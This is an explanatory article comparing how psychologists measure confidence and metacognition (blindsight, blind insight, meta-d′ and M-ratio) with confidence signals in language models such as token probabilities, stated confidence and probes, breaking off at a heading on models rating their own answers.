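# When confidence measures disagree: what research on human metacognition offers for language models

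## What counts as a confidence signal, and when do two of them conflict?

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A student uses it when she rereads a paragraph she didn't understand, and so does a witness who says "I think the car was blue, but I'm not sure". Psychologists have often studied monitoring by asking people a question, asking how confident they are in their answer, and checking whether the more confident answers are right more often. Experiments of this kind go back to the late nineteenth century.

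Since about 2023, researchers have applied the idea of metacognition to large language models. These are the systems behind chatbots, and they produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey that work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition of metacognition for a model. Some papers use the word for any step in which a model revises its own output. Confidence is easier to define, because researchers can compare it with whether the answer was right.

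Researchers can't observe confidence directly, so they rely on indirect measures. Psychologists use ratings, bets, hesitations and brain recordings. People studying a language model use output probabilities, repeated samples and the confidence level it outputs when asked. Sometimes these measures disagree about the same answer, and researchers have to decide which to believe. Psychologists were debating how to do that long before language models existed.

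### The answer and the judgement about the answer

When someone is asked "What is the capital of Australia?", naming a city is the type-1 task, and judging whether that answer is correct is the type-2 task. A person who says "Sydney, but I may well be wrong" has failed the type-1 task but done rather well on the type-2 task. A person who says "Canberra, but that's a pure guess" has done the reverse.

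In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) use a two-by-two table to classify answers by whether they are correct and whether confidence in them is high or low. High confidence in a correct answer is a type-2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong one is a type-2 false alarm. Type-2 performance depends only on how well confidence tracks correctness, not on what the question was about.

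A confidence signal is anything that has a value for each answer and that a researcher can score against whether the answer is correct. It doesn't have to be a report or a number between 0 and 1.

### Measures in people

- Confidence ratings: after answering, the person marks how sure they are, on anything from a "guess"/"sure" choice to a scale from 0 to 100. In a newer variant the person makes two decisions and says which is more likely to be right, which removes the need for a scale.
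- Visibility reports: in experiments on perception, the person describes how clearly they saw the stimulus. The common Perceptual Awareness Scale has four steps, from "no experience" to "an absolutely clear image".
- Post-decision wagers: the person bets a small or a large sum on the answer just given, and wins money if it was right.
- Opting out: the experimenter offers a smaller but certain reward in place of the gamble on being right. This works with animals. In the task that *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* models, monkeys judged which way a patch of dots was drifting, and on half the trials they could take a guaranteed small drop of juice instead.
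- Response time: the experimenter times the answer, and usually treats a slow one as a less confident one. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* gives a reason why time should matter. If the brain accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a bound, confidence is the probability of being correct given that evidence and the time it took to arrive.
- Brain and bodily signals: scalp electrodes, a scanner or a camera pointed at the pupil record activity around the time of the answer, and the researcher looks for a component that differs between sure and unsure answers, or between right and wrong ones.

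A measure earns its place on this list by its relation to accuracy. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, for example, reports that two monkeys were more accurate when the sure reward was available and they declined it than when it was never on offer. So the animals were declining it on the trials where they had better evidence. (Papers on monkeys often call this task "post-decision wagering" as well, although the sure option replaces the answer instead of following it.)

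People's confidence ratings, visibility reports and bets correlate, but they aren't interchangeable. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Sandberg and colleagues that gave all three the same four-point format and changed only the instructions. Visibility reports followed performance on a visual identification task most closely, then confidence ratings, then bets. Sandberg's team preferred the explanation that people were following the instructions, which told them to report different things.

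### Signals in language models

- Token-probability confidence: for a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads off the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose. For a longer answer the usual choice is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i)$, or its exponential.
- The probability of "true", which papers write as P(True): the researcher shows the model the question and its proposed answer in a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. With $\ell$ for the log-probability of each reply, the score is $e^{\ell_{\text{True}}}/(e^{\ell_{\text{True}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{False}}})$.
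- Sampled agreement: the researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts the share of samples that give the same answer.
- Stated confidence: the prompt asks for a number or a phrase, and the model writes one.
- Abstention: the prompt offers a way out. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for instance, the model sees its own earlier answer and either commits to it or replaces it with "I don't know".
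- Probes: the researcher records the model's internal activations as it finishes an answer, and trains a simple classifier to predict from them whether the answer is correct. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a logistic regression on the final hidden state, and takes its predicted probability as the confidence score.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, divide confidence signals into explicit ones, which the model puts into words, and implicit ones, which the researcher infers. They compare the implicit kind to research on rats, where experimenters infer an animal's confidence from its willingness to wait for a reward. They also note that agreement among a model's sampled answers resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory of human confidence, in which people feel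 sure to the extent that the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

Some of the parallels are inexact. A token probability is the probability of a piece of text, so a model that knows Australia's capital may still split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". A probe differs from every other signal on either list because the researcher trains it on answers already marked right or wrong. It therefore measures what information a classifier can extract from the activations, which the model itself may or may not use.

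### Calibration and discrimination

"Good confidence" can mean either good calibration or good discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. With perfect calibration, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are correct. Discrimination is how well the signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its overall level.

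An invented example, adapted from one by Fleming and Lau, shows how they differ. Suppose somebody answers ten questions and gets six right, and we have two signals for each answer.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Value on each of the 6 correct answers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Value on each of the 4 wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean confidence (accuracy is 0.6) | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.38 | 0 |
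| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.240 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Signal A scores the correct answer higher in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. Signal B gives both answers the same score in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

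Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Signal A is 0.1 too low on six answers and 0.8 too high on four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Signal B has a single bin, in which mean confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It combines calibration and resolution, which is how far accuracy varies from one confidence level to another. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution. Signal A scores 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262, and signal B scores 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24. Signal B therefore scores slightly better, even though it can't help someone who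 has time to double-check only four of the ten answers decide which four to check.

Signal A is also much easier to fix. Anyone who knows how it behaved on past questions can read its 0.9 as "right" and its 0.8 as "wrong", and these labels will be perfectly accurate if the pattern holds on new questions. Relabelling signal B can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration still matters, because a patient who hears "86% sure" from a system that is right 60% of the time has been misled, even if the system's AUROC is 1.

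Most real signals fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that a general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't affect AUROC. However, Fleming and Lau note that AUROC still rises when the type-1 task gets easier, a problem that led Maniscalco and Lau to develop the measure meta-d′.

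### Three ways to conflict

Two signals conflict in level when one is higher on average than the other over the same set of answers. They can only be compared this way if both are on a probability scale. A rating of 4 out of 6, for example, can't be compared directly with a token probability of 0.7.

Two signals conflict in ranking when one places an answer above another and the other places it below. Any two signals can conflict in this way, even if they have different units, as a bet and a response time do. Halving every value of a signal would greatly change its level but not its ranking. Two signals can also have the same mean and AUROC but be wrong about different answers, so equal summary scores don't rule out a conflict.

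The third kind concerns a single answer. For example, a model writes "90% confident" and then, when given the option, replaces its answer with "I don't know". This is the kind users run into, and it is the hardest to interpret because a yes-or-no verdict depends on a criterion, the cut-off above which a person or a model commits to an answer. One of the wrong answers above scored 0.8 on signal A and 0.6 on signal B. With a cut-off of 0.7 for both, the model should answer according to A and abstain according to B. Raising the cut-off for A to 0.85 makes them agree, so the apparent conflict was a difference in level. Checking the answer key doesn't settle such a case either, because one wrong answer doesn't refute a confidence of 0.6, or even of 0.9.

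### Conflicts in models

Conflicts of level are easy to find in language models and can be very large. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and drew their conclusions about confidence from five of them. They used five benchmarks, five versions of each prompt and 500 questions for every combination. They calculated token-probability confidence as the probability of the chosen label at the first token, divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For stated confidence, they sent a follow-up request for a decimal between 0 and 1, so both signals refer to the same answers.

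On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question, the five models came out as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy | Stated minus token-probability confidence | ECE of token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 60 points | 60 points | 0.085 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 71 points | 49 points | 0.125 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 61 points | 47 points | 0.192 |
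| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 67 points | 34 points | 0.315 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 78 points | 25 points | 0.497 |

The last two columns run in opposite directions. The two signals are closest together in Gemma-3-4B, whose token probabilities are the worst calibrated of the five models, and furthest apart in Llama-3.2-3B, whose token probabilities are the best calibrated. This follows fairly directly from the high confidence that all five models state on this test, since the gap closes only when the token probabilities are too high as well. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat agreement between signals as a sign that both are right.

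The models' overconfidence varies by benchmark. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference in calibration error between the two signals was typically near zero or favoured stated confidence, though individual cases favoured either signal. On MMLU-Pro, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not change the direction of any gap, and it changed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by less than 10 points in four of the five models. Llama-3.2-3B's gap fell from 60 to 32 points, but the second figure rests on the only version of the prompt that produced enough usable replies. The audit does not establish whether any of these results extend to open-ended answers or to much larger models.

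Sometimes researchers have no stated confidence to compare. With the baseline wording of the question, Karmakar and Chatterjee could not extract a usable confidence number from 99.8% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment benchmark, 99.4% on news topics, 95% on a test of logical inference, 79% on school science and 58% on MMLU-Pro. With another wording, the failure rate on the sentiment benchmark fell to about 1%. They excluded any combination in which more than a fifth of the replies failed, which was right because a missing number does not indicate low confidence.

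Token-probability confidence depends on whether a label's probability is divided by the total probability of the valid labels. Across the audit, this choice changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on the sentiment benchmark with a prompt that changed the output format, the error was 0.891 without the division and 0.066 with it. Papers report both versions of this confidence under the same name.

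Which signal ranks answers better depends just as much on procedure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness grade fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability had 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. The better signal changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes that were clear of statistical noise. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and a prompt that only asked for a short answer was enough to eliminate the advantage of stated confidence. Kim and Kang recommend measuring token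 probability with the prompt where the score will be used. That seems right, but it means we can't say which signal ranks answers better without specifying the prompt.

Sampled agreement often does well against other confidence signals. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), it had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but required roughly ten times as much computation.

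Always choosing the confidence signal that best predicts correctness would ignore what other signals can predict. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated and token-based confidence correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.4. It also reports that stated confidence predicts accuracy less well, but adds information that token-based confidence lacks about when a model will abstain. Similarly, when a person's bets and ratings disagree, one may track accuracy better while the other is better evidence of what the person experienced or is about to do. When two signals conflict, what would justify preferring one over the other?

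## Can people answer correctly while reporting that they are guessing?

Blindsight is the most closely studied conflict between what people report and what they can do. It can follow damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the area at the back of the brain through which most visual information enters the cortex. V1 in each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field, so someone who loses it on the left says they see nothing to the right. Yet some of these patients do far better than chance on questions about things in the blind area when an experimenter persuades them to guess.

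### DB and GY

*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with the first demonstration, in 1973. Their patients could locate stimuli that they said they couldn't see. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues, who tested a man known as DB, named this "blindsight" a year later. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how they first asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed in his blind field. His eye movements matched its position only weakly, but when he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. How much he seemed able to do therefore depended on how he indicated his guess. DB could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one.

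It is hard to base a theory on DB, because metal clips in his brain have prevented researchers from mapping the lesion and later reports suggest that he recovered some ordinary sight. Much of the later debate is about another patient, GY, who lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight.

*Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes a detection test that Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz gave GY in 1997. Each trial had two 600-millisecond intervals. A black circle flashed three times in one of them, at a location in his blind field, and GY had to say which interval it was, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing. When he knew in advance where the circles would appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another, and he reported being aware of something on 65% and 62% of trials, respectively.

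Those figures set a minimum for his accuracy on the remaining trials. At the first location, he reported no awareness on 35 of every 100 trials and made only two errors, so he must have been right on at least 33 of those 35. At the second, he was right on at least 35 of 38. GY could therefore answer correctly while denying any awareness of what he was answering about, though it is much harder to establish what that denial means.

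### How caution alone can produce the pattern

In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith argued that blindsight might be no more than poor vision combined with a reluctance to say "I see it". Their argument relies on signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence. Suppose every trial produces some internal evidence that a stimulus is there. This evidence varies around 0 on blank trials and around a higher value on trials with a stimulus, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two averages is d′ ("d-prime"), the observer's sensitivity. The observer says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion, and can set that criterion anywhere.

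Take an observer with a d′ of 1.5 and a very strict criterion, 3 standard deviations above the blank-trial average. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of stimuli that this observer reports seeing is

$$1-\Phi(3-1.5)=1-\Phi(1.5)\approx 0.07.$$

In a two-alternative forced choice the observer doesn't need a criterion. They compare the evidence from the two intervals and pick the larger. The difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of √2, so the share of correct choices is

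$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(1.06)\approx 0.86.$$

An observer who says "I saw nothing" 93% of the time when something was there would therefore be right on 86% of forced choices. With a neutral criterion, halfway between the two averages, the same observer would miss the stimulus much less often but would still be right on 86% of forced choices.

| d′ = 1.5 | Neutral criterion (0.75) | Strict criterion (3) |
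|---|---|---|
| Says "seen" when a stimulus is there | 77% | 7% |
| Says "seen" on a blank trial | 23% | 0.1% |
| Correct in yes/no detection, half the trials blank | 77% | 53% |
| Correct in two-alternative forced choice | 86% | 86% |

A strict criterion makes yes/no detection look close to guessing, even though the observer has lost no information. Such a criterion is plausible for GY, because Azzopardi and Cowey measured his criterion in a yes/no task at 1.867 standard deviations above the neutral point. With a d′ of only 1, an observer that cautious would report about 9% of stimuli and still get 76% of forced choices right. Phillips compares GY with people of normal vision who were trying to detect barely visible targets. They also tended to be cautious, and the less sensitive they were, the more cautious they tended to be. GY was at the extreme of that pattern but not far outside it.

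Persuh (2018), in *Measuring Perceptual Consciousness*, argues that someone who says "seen" or "unseen" is also discriminating a stimulus from its background, and that experimenters can score this with d′ as they would any other discrimination. On this view, a "seen" report gives researchers no special access to experience that a forced choice lacks. The two are different tasks, and a person may simply be better at one of them.

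### What a criterion does not explain

If GY differed from other people only in his criterion, his sensitivity should be the same in yes/no and forced-choice detection tasks once the √2 is allowed for. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) tested this in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* by giving GY both tasks with the same stimulus and measuring his sensitivity in each independently of his criterion. To do that, a researcher collects several levels of response instead of just yes or no, and traces how hits and false alarms rise together as the observer becomes more willing to say yes. GY's sensitivity was significantly higher in the forced-choice task, while the sensitivity of people with normal vision was not.

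So a strict criterion can't be the whole explanation, though it may be for some stimuli. In a follow-up the next year, Azzopardi and Cowey found the gap for static targets but not for moving ones. With moving targets, GY performed as the calculation above predicts for a cautious observer.

The static gap seen in one man also appears in monkeys. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. The animals answered with eye movements and were more sensitive in a forced-choice task than in a yes/no task with identical stimuli. The gap disappeared when the experimenters showed barely visible stimuli to the undamaged side, so faintness alone doesn't produce it.

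There are two main ways to account for the gap. One, which *The nature of blindsight* sets out, is that some information is available for discrimination but not for detection, and is therefore unconscious. The other keeps a single source of information and supposes that the criterion moves about. If it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of σ, the variation adds to the noise in the evidence, and the measured yes/no sensitivity falls to

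$$d'_{\text{yes/no}}=\frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

If the criterion varied across trials with σ = 1, a true d′ of 1.5 would be measured as 1.06. Forced choice avoids this loss because comparing two intervals doesn't require a criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001. They also found that GY's answer on one trial influenced his answer on the next, as one would expect if his criterion was unstable.

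Ko and Lau proposed a model in 2012 of why a criterion might become strict and unstable after brain damage. The lesion weakens the signal, but the patient keeps a criterion suited to the old, strong signal, so almost nothing exceeds it. They then simulated an observer who adjusts the criterion by a simple learning rule. After a gradual loss of sensitivity, the criterion settled at a good value, but after a sudden loss it kept shifting. Phillips accepts this as a proof of concept, but objects that nobody has shown that people use this learning rule. He also suspects that part of the simulated result comes from a workaround for cases where the criterion became infinite. The model also doesn't obviously explain why the instability should affect static targets and not moving ones, since GY lost his normal sight of both on the same day.

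### Is it faint conscious vision?

Phillips thinks that blindsight patients see consciously but very badly, and don't call it seeing. Part of his evidence is that patients' reports change with the question. Stoerig and Barth flashed a white stimulus at many points in GY's blind field. He hardly ever pressed a button when told to press it if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of the same field when told to press it if he was aware of something.

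The response options people are given also matter. A patient known as SL first labelled her perception on each trial as "seen" or "guessed", and later used a four-step scale. Her "guessed" turned out to cover both "no experience" and "weak experience", so for her, at least, it didn't always mean that she had nothing to go on. On trials where she chose "no experience", she did no better than chance.

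Phillips also offers an explanation for why a patient would be so reluctant to report seeing anything. GY's remaining vision on his blind side seems to lack colour, shape and objects. GY compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Someone with good vision on the other side might well not call that seeing. GY had also thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and he read the scientific papers about himself.

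Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* by focusing on a comparison within one person. Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he could discriminate equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Tiredness, boredom or a cautious personality would have affected both sides. He was also about as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side as on the good side, so his caution was specific to reports of awareness. Phillips answers that equal scores don't imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light from the position of the lamp, and somebody who can't recognise shapes can read it from the colour. Their scores may match although they see different things, and they may set different criteria for saying "I saw it".

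Michel and Lau find another weakness in the case for faint vision. Even if GY feels that something has happened, the feeling can explain his answers only if it contains the feature he is answering about. He couldn't tell from a vague sense of an event whether a line was horizontal. They point out that SL performed at chance in four of her five tasks, yet reported some awareness more than half the time. She may have been reporting that something appeared, not what it was.

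The deepest disagreement is about what a criterion is. Phillips thinks it governs only what a person is willing to report. Michel and Lau argue that there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level below which neural activity doesn't become experience. They note that neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but people don't see a faint elephant when this happens. A lesion might leave signals strong enough to guide a forced choice but too weak to cross that level. They cite experiments in which researchers shifted animals' detection criterion by altering activity in the visual cortex of mice or a midbrain area of monkeys. On this account, GY's reports were accurate, and his criterion was unstable because experimenters asked him to say "yes" to things he didn't see, so he had no experience to base it on.

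Yes/no answers can't decide between these positions, because a shift in either kind of criterion produces the same answers. Michel and Lau concede this, so the case for a perceptual criterion has to rest on other evidence. Phillips prefers his account because it needs only one criterion, which is a reasonable default but a weak argument if the animal results hold up. His evidence establishes the more modest claim that a "no" to a single question is poor evidence that a person experienced nothing.

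The dispute leaves out that GY's criterion for seeing may have affected what he could do with visual information, as well as what he said about it. Persaud and Cowey showed him a pattern above or below the centre of his blind field and asked him to choose the place where it had *not* appeared. With high-contrast patterns, he chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to find it (64%). He evidently had the information, and could have used it by reversing his first guess. Phillips suggests that GY reversed his guess only when he saw the pattern. With such a strict criterion for seeing, he would rarely have done so.

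### Confidence without accuracy

People can classify strings of letters above chance while believing that they are guessing. Psychologists found this pattern, which resembles blindsight, using artificial grammar learning. In this task, participants memorise strings of letters that seem random but follow a set of rules. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules, without saying what they were, and asks which of a new set of strings obey them. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) later reported the opposite pattern in the same task. Some participants answered no better than chance, but still tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

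Scott and colleagues pooled eight experiments from their own laboratory, with 450 students in total. Each student judged 60 or 64 new strings, half of which followed the rules, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 50 (a coin flip) to 100 (certain). Students were trained on one of two grammars, and the strings that were correct for one group were incorrect for the other, so nobody could do well just because some strings looked more regular.

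The difficulty was finding people who really were at chance, because anyone's score is partly luck. If researchers pick out the lowest scorers, they get people who were unlucky as well as people who knew nothing, and the unlucky ones will do better on the next set of trials (regression to the mean). Persuh raises the same worry about studies of unconscious perception that analyse only the trials on which people said they saw nothing.

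Scott and colleagues chose participants by their performance on the early trials and analysed only the later ones. They first selected everyone with a d′ of zero or below on the first half of the test, but the group's average d′ on the second half was 0.20, clearly above chance. They then selected on the first three-quarters instead, which left 33 people. Their average d′ on the final quarter was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.18.

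These 33 students' confidence still helped distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Scott and colleagues counted any rating above 50 as confident and measured this relationship with type-2 d′, which is zero when confidence and accuracy are unrelated. It was 0.23 for these students, significantly above zero (p = 0.028) and about the same as for the 165 students who classified above chance.

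Standard detection theory doesn't allow confidence to track accuracy when d′ is zero, if confidence and choice use the same evidence. The evidence then has the same distribution whether or not a string obeys the rules, so strong evidence is as likely to lead to a wrong answer as weak evidence. Scott and colleagues checked several other explanations for the result. One was the unstable criterion from the blindsight debate, which could have hidden real accuracy. They simulated students with a true d′ of 0.46 and a very unstable criterion, and measured d′ still averaged 0.26, well above what they had observed.

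Oddly, the 33 students performed at chance when they were confident, with 50% of their answers right, and below chance when they said they had no confidence at all, with 42% right. Scott and colleagues suggest that the students may have registered some of their errors without knowing it, and that this lowered their confidence. Whatever the cause, reversing every answer marked as a guess would have made 58% of those answers right, so the students had some information about the grammar that they didn't use in their classifications.

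This result is suggestive but weak, despite its p-value of 0.028. The final quarter of the test has only 15 or 16 strings per person, and the researchers chose the three-quarters split after the half split had failed. They also had to exclude anyone whose final quarter lacked the mix of answers needed to calculate both measures, which left only 198 of the 450 students. The blindsight findings are stronger evidence, since GY's accuracy is beyond doubt and the gap for static targets also appears in monkeys.

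If blind insight is real, accuracy and confidence can each miss information that the other picks up. Someone who relied only on accuracy would conclude that the 33 students had learned nothing, and someone who relied only on reports would conclude that nothing from GY's right side was reaching him. So neither case tells us which measure, in general, reveals what a person knows.

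## How can confidence signals be compared without mistaking caution for ignorance?

Caution can make a person look blind in a yes/no test, and it can distort comparisons of confidence ratings in the same way. Someone who rarely says "I'm sure" may judge their own answers poorly, or may just want a lot of evidence before saying so. Type-2 signal detection theory applies the model from the blindsight debate to confidence, so researchers can estimate how well people judge their own answers separately from how cautious they are.

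### One piece of evidence, two judgements

Suppose dots drift left or right, each on half the trials, and an observer has to say which. The observer's evidence on each trial is a single number, x. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −1 when the dots drift left and +1 when they drift right, so d′ is 2. An unbiased observer answers "right" whenever x is above 0 and is correct on Φ(1) ≈ 84% of trials.

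The same number can supply the confidence. The further x lies from the midpoint, the more likely the answer is to be correct, so an ideal observer says "sure" whenever x is more than some distance t from 0. That distance is the type-2 criterion. When the dots drift right, the observer is sure and correct if x is above t, and sure but wrong if x is below −t. Dividing by the shares of correct and wrong answers gives

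$$P(\text{sure}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{\Phi(1-t)}{\Phi(1)},\qquad P(\text{sure}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{\Phi(-1-t)}{\Phi(-1)}.$$

When t is 1, these are 0.500/0.841 = 59% and 0.023/0.159 = 14%. When t is 2, they fall to 19% and about 1%.

| Criterion t | Sure when correct | Sure when wrong | Difference | Difference in z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 42% | 40 points | 1.12 |
| 1 | 59% | 14% | 45 points | 1.30 |
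| 2 | 19% | 1% | 18 points | 1.50 |

The evidence and accuracy are the same in every row, and only the criterion changes. Yet the simple difference would make the strictest observer seem to have less than half as much insight as the observer in the row above. Converting the percentages to z-scores removes the effect of the criterion in a type-1 task, but here it makes the strictest observer look best. The conversion assumes bell-shaped distributions, but the evidence behind the correct answers is a bell curve cut off at the midpoint.

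A type-2 ROC curve avoids the problem by using every possible criterion. It plots the share of correct answers rated "sure" against the share of wrong answers rated "sure" as t varies, and the area under the curve is the AUROC. This observer's AUROC is 0.80. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would score only 0.66, despite also using all its evidence. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that a harder task forces more guesses, and nobody can tell which guesses will be right. So AUROC corrects for caution, but a low value may mean only that the task was hard.

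### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau's 2012 solution was to express the quality of confidence ratings in units of d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings a person actually gave. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* specifies that this ideal observer must share the person's bias towards one answer or the other.

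To estimate meta-d′, a researcher first calculates d′ and the type-1 criterion from the answers alone, then counts how often the person gave each rating for each combination of stimulus and answer. A program tries different values of meta-d′ and the confidence cut-offs, and keeps those that make the observed counts most probable. For an unbiased observer with two ratings, the predictions are the two formulas above with half of meta-d′ in place of the 1. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives two constraints: the cut-offs must stay in order, and the type-1 criterion divided by meta-d′ must equal the observed criterion divided by d′. A Bayesian version returns a range of plausible values instead of a single one.

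M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. Suppose a person is right 84% of the time, with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, so her M-ratio is 0.5. Her confidence ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal observer who is right 69% of the time. If she says "sure" on 59% of her right answers, she'll also say it on 36% of her wrong ones, whereas an ideal observer with her d′ would say it on 14% of the wrong ones. Being more or less cautious would change how often she says "sure" on both right and wrong answers, but not her M-ratio.

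Her M-ratio does not necessarily mean that half of her evidence was lost before she gave the rating. Her confidence criterion may have varied from trial to trial, as GY's criterion for seeing may have done, and this variation lowers M-ratio even if the evidence reaches the rating intact. Liu and colleagues describe values below 1 in language models as metacognitive loss, but Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns researchers not to assume such a loss. Values above 1 are also possible, for example when more evidence arrives after the answer.

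### How the measure behaves in people

M-ratio rests on the same assumptions as the dot example: two possible stimuli, one dimension of evidence, and equal variance around both averages. If the variances are unequal, M-ratio can be misleading even for an ideal observer. Suppose the evidence varies more when the dots drift right. Large positive values of x then come almost entirely from rightward dots, so confidence in "right" is a very good guide to accuracy. Large negative values come from rightward dots more often than the equal-variance model predicts, so confidence in "left" is a worse guide. If we fit a model that assumes equal variance, we will mistake this mismatch for a fact about the observer's insight.

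Rahnev compared 17 measures on six large datasets from perception experiments with two possible answers. All 17 passed a basic test of validity, since each fell when he lowered the confidence on some correct answers and raised it on some wrong ones. They differed much more in how they responded to factors that should not affect them, such as task difficulty. Moving from the hardest to the easiest stimuli raised AUROC by 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47, on average. M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, fell by 0.18, a small effect. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ did worse, as the result fell by 0.58.

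Rahnev also recoded people's ratings to make them artificially more or less confident. Higher confidence raised M-ratio by 0.27 standard deviations, meta-d′ by 0.44 and AUROC by 0.51. In theory, AUROC shouldn't have changed. A plausible explanation is that the rating scale has only a few steps, so a shift towards one end gives different levels of evidence the same rating, but Rahnev says it is hard to determine why most of the measures show the dependences they do. A bias towards one of the two answers made no detectable difference to any measure, although this test had only ten participants.

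Matthias Guggenmos had earlier found a similar dependence on performance in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, which used a shared collection of 145 datasets. M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. In his simulations, it rose with d′ up to about 2, then declined slightly. M-ratio can also be extreme when there isn't much data. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 4% of people had a negative M-ratio and 10% had one above 1.5.

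Reliability may be the biggest problem when comparing individuals. Guggenmos split each person's trials into two sets and found that their M-ratios correlated at 0.6 or less when each set had fewer than 400 trials. Rahnev got much better agreement, above 0.83 with only 100 trials, by using datasets with a single condition or analysing each difficulty level separately. But when he compared the same 70 people on different days, the reliability of M-ratio was 0.16 with 50 trials and only 0.42 with 400. The figure for d′ was 0.84. These results come from a single dataset, so the exact numbers may differ in others, but a person's M-ratio on one day seems to be a poor guide to their M-ratio on another.

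Both authors warn that mixing easy and hard trials can inflate M-ratio, because people can give high ratings to the easy trials and low ratings to the hard ones without getting better at judging answers of equal difficulty. Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default because none of the other 16 measures clearly beats it. He suggests reporting more than one measure and keeping d′ above 1, since M-ratio divides by d′ and becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero.

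### Models that rate their own answers

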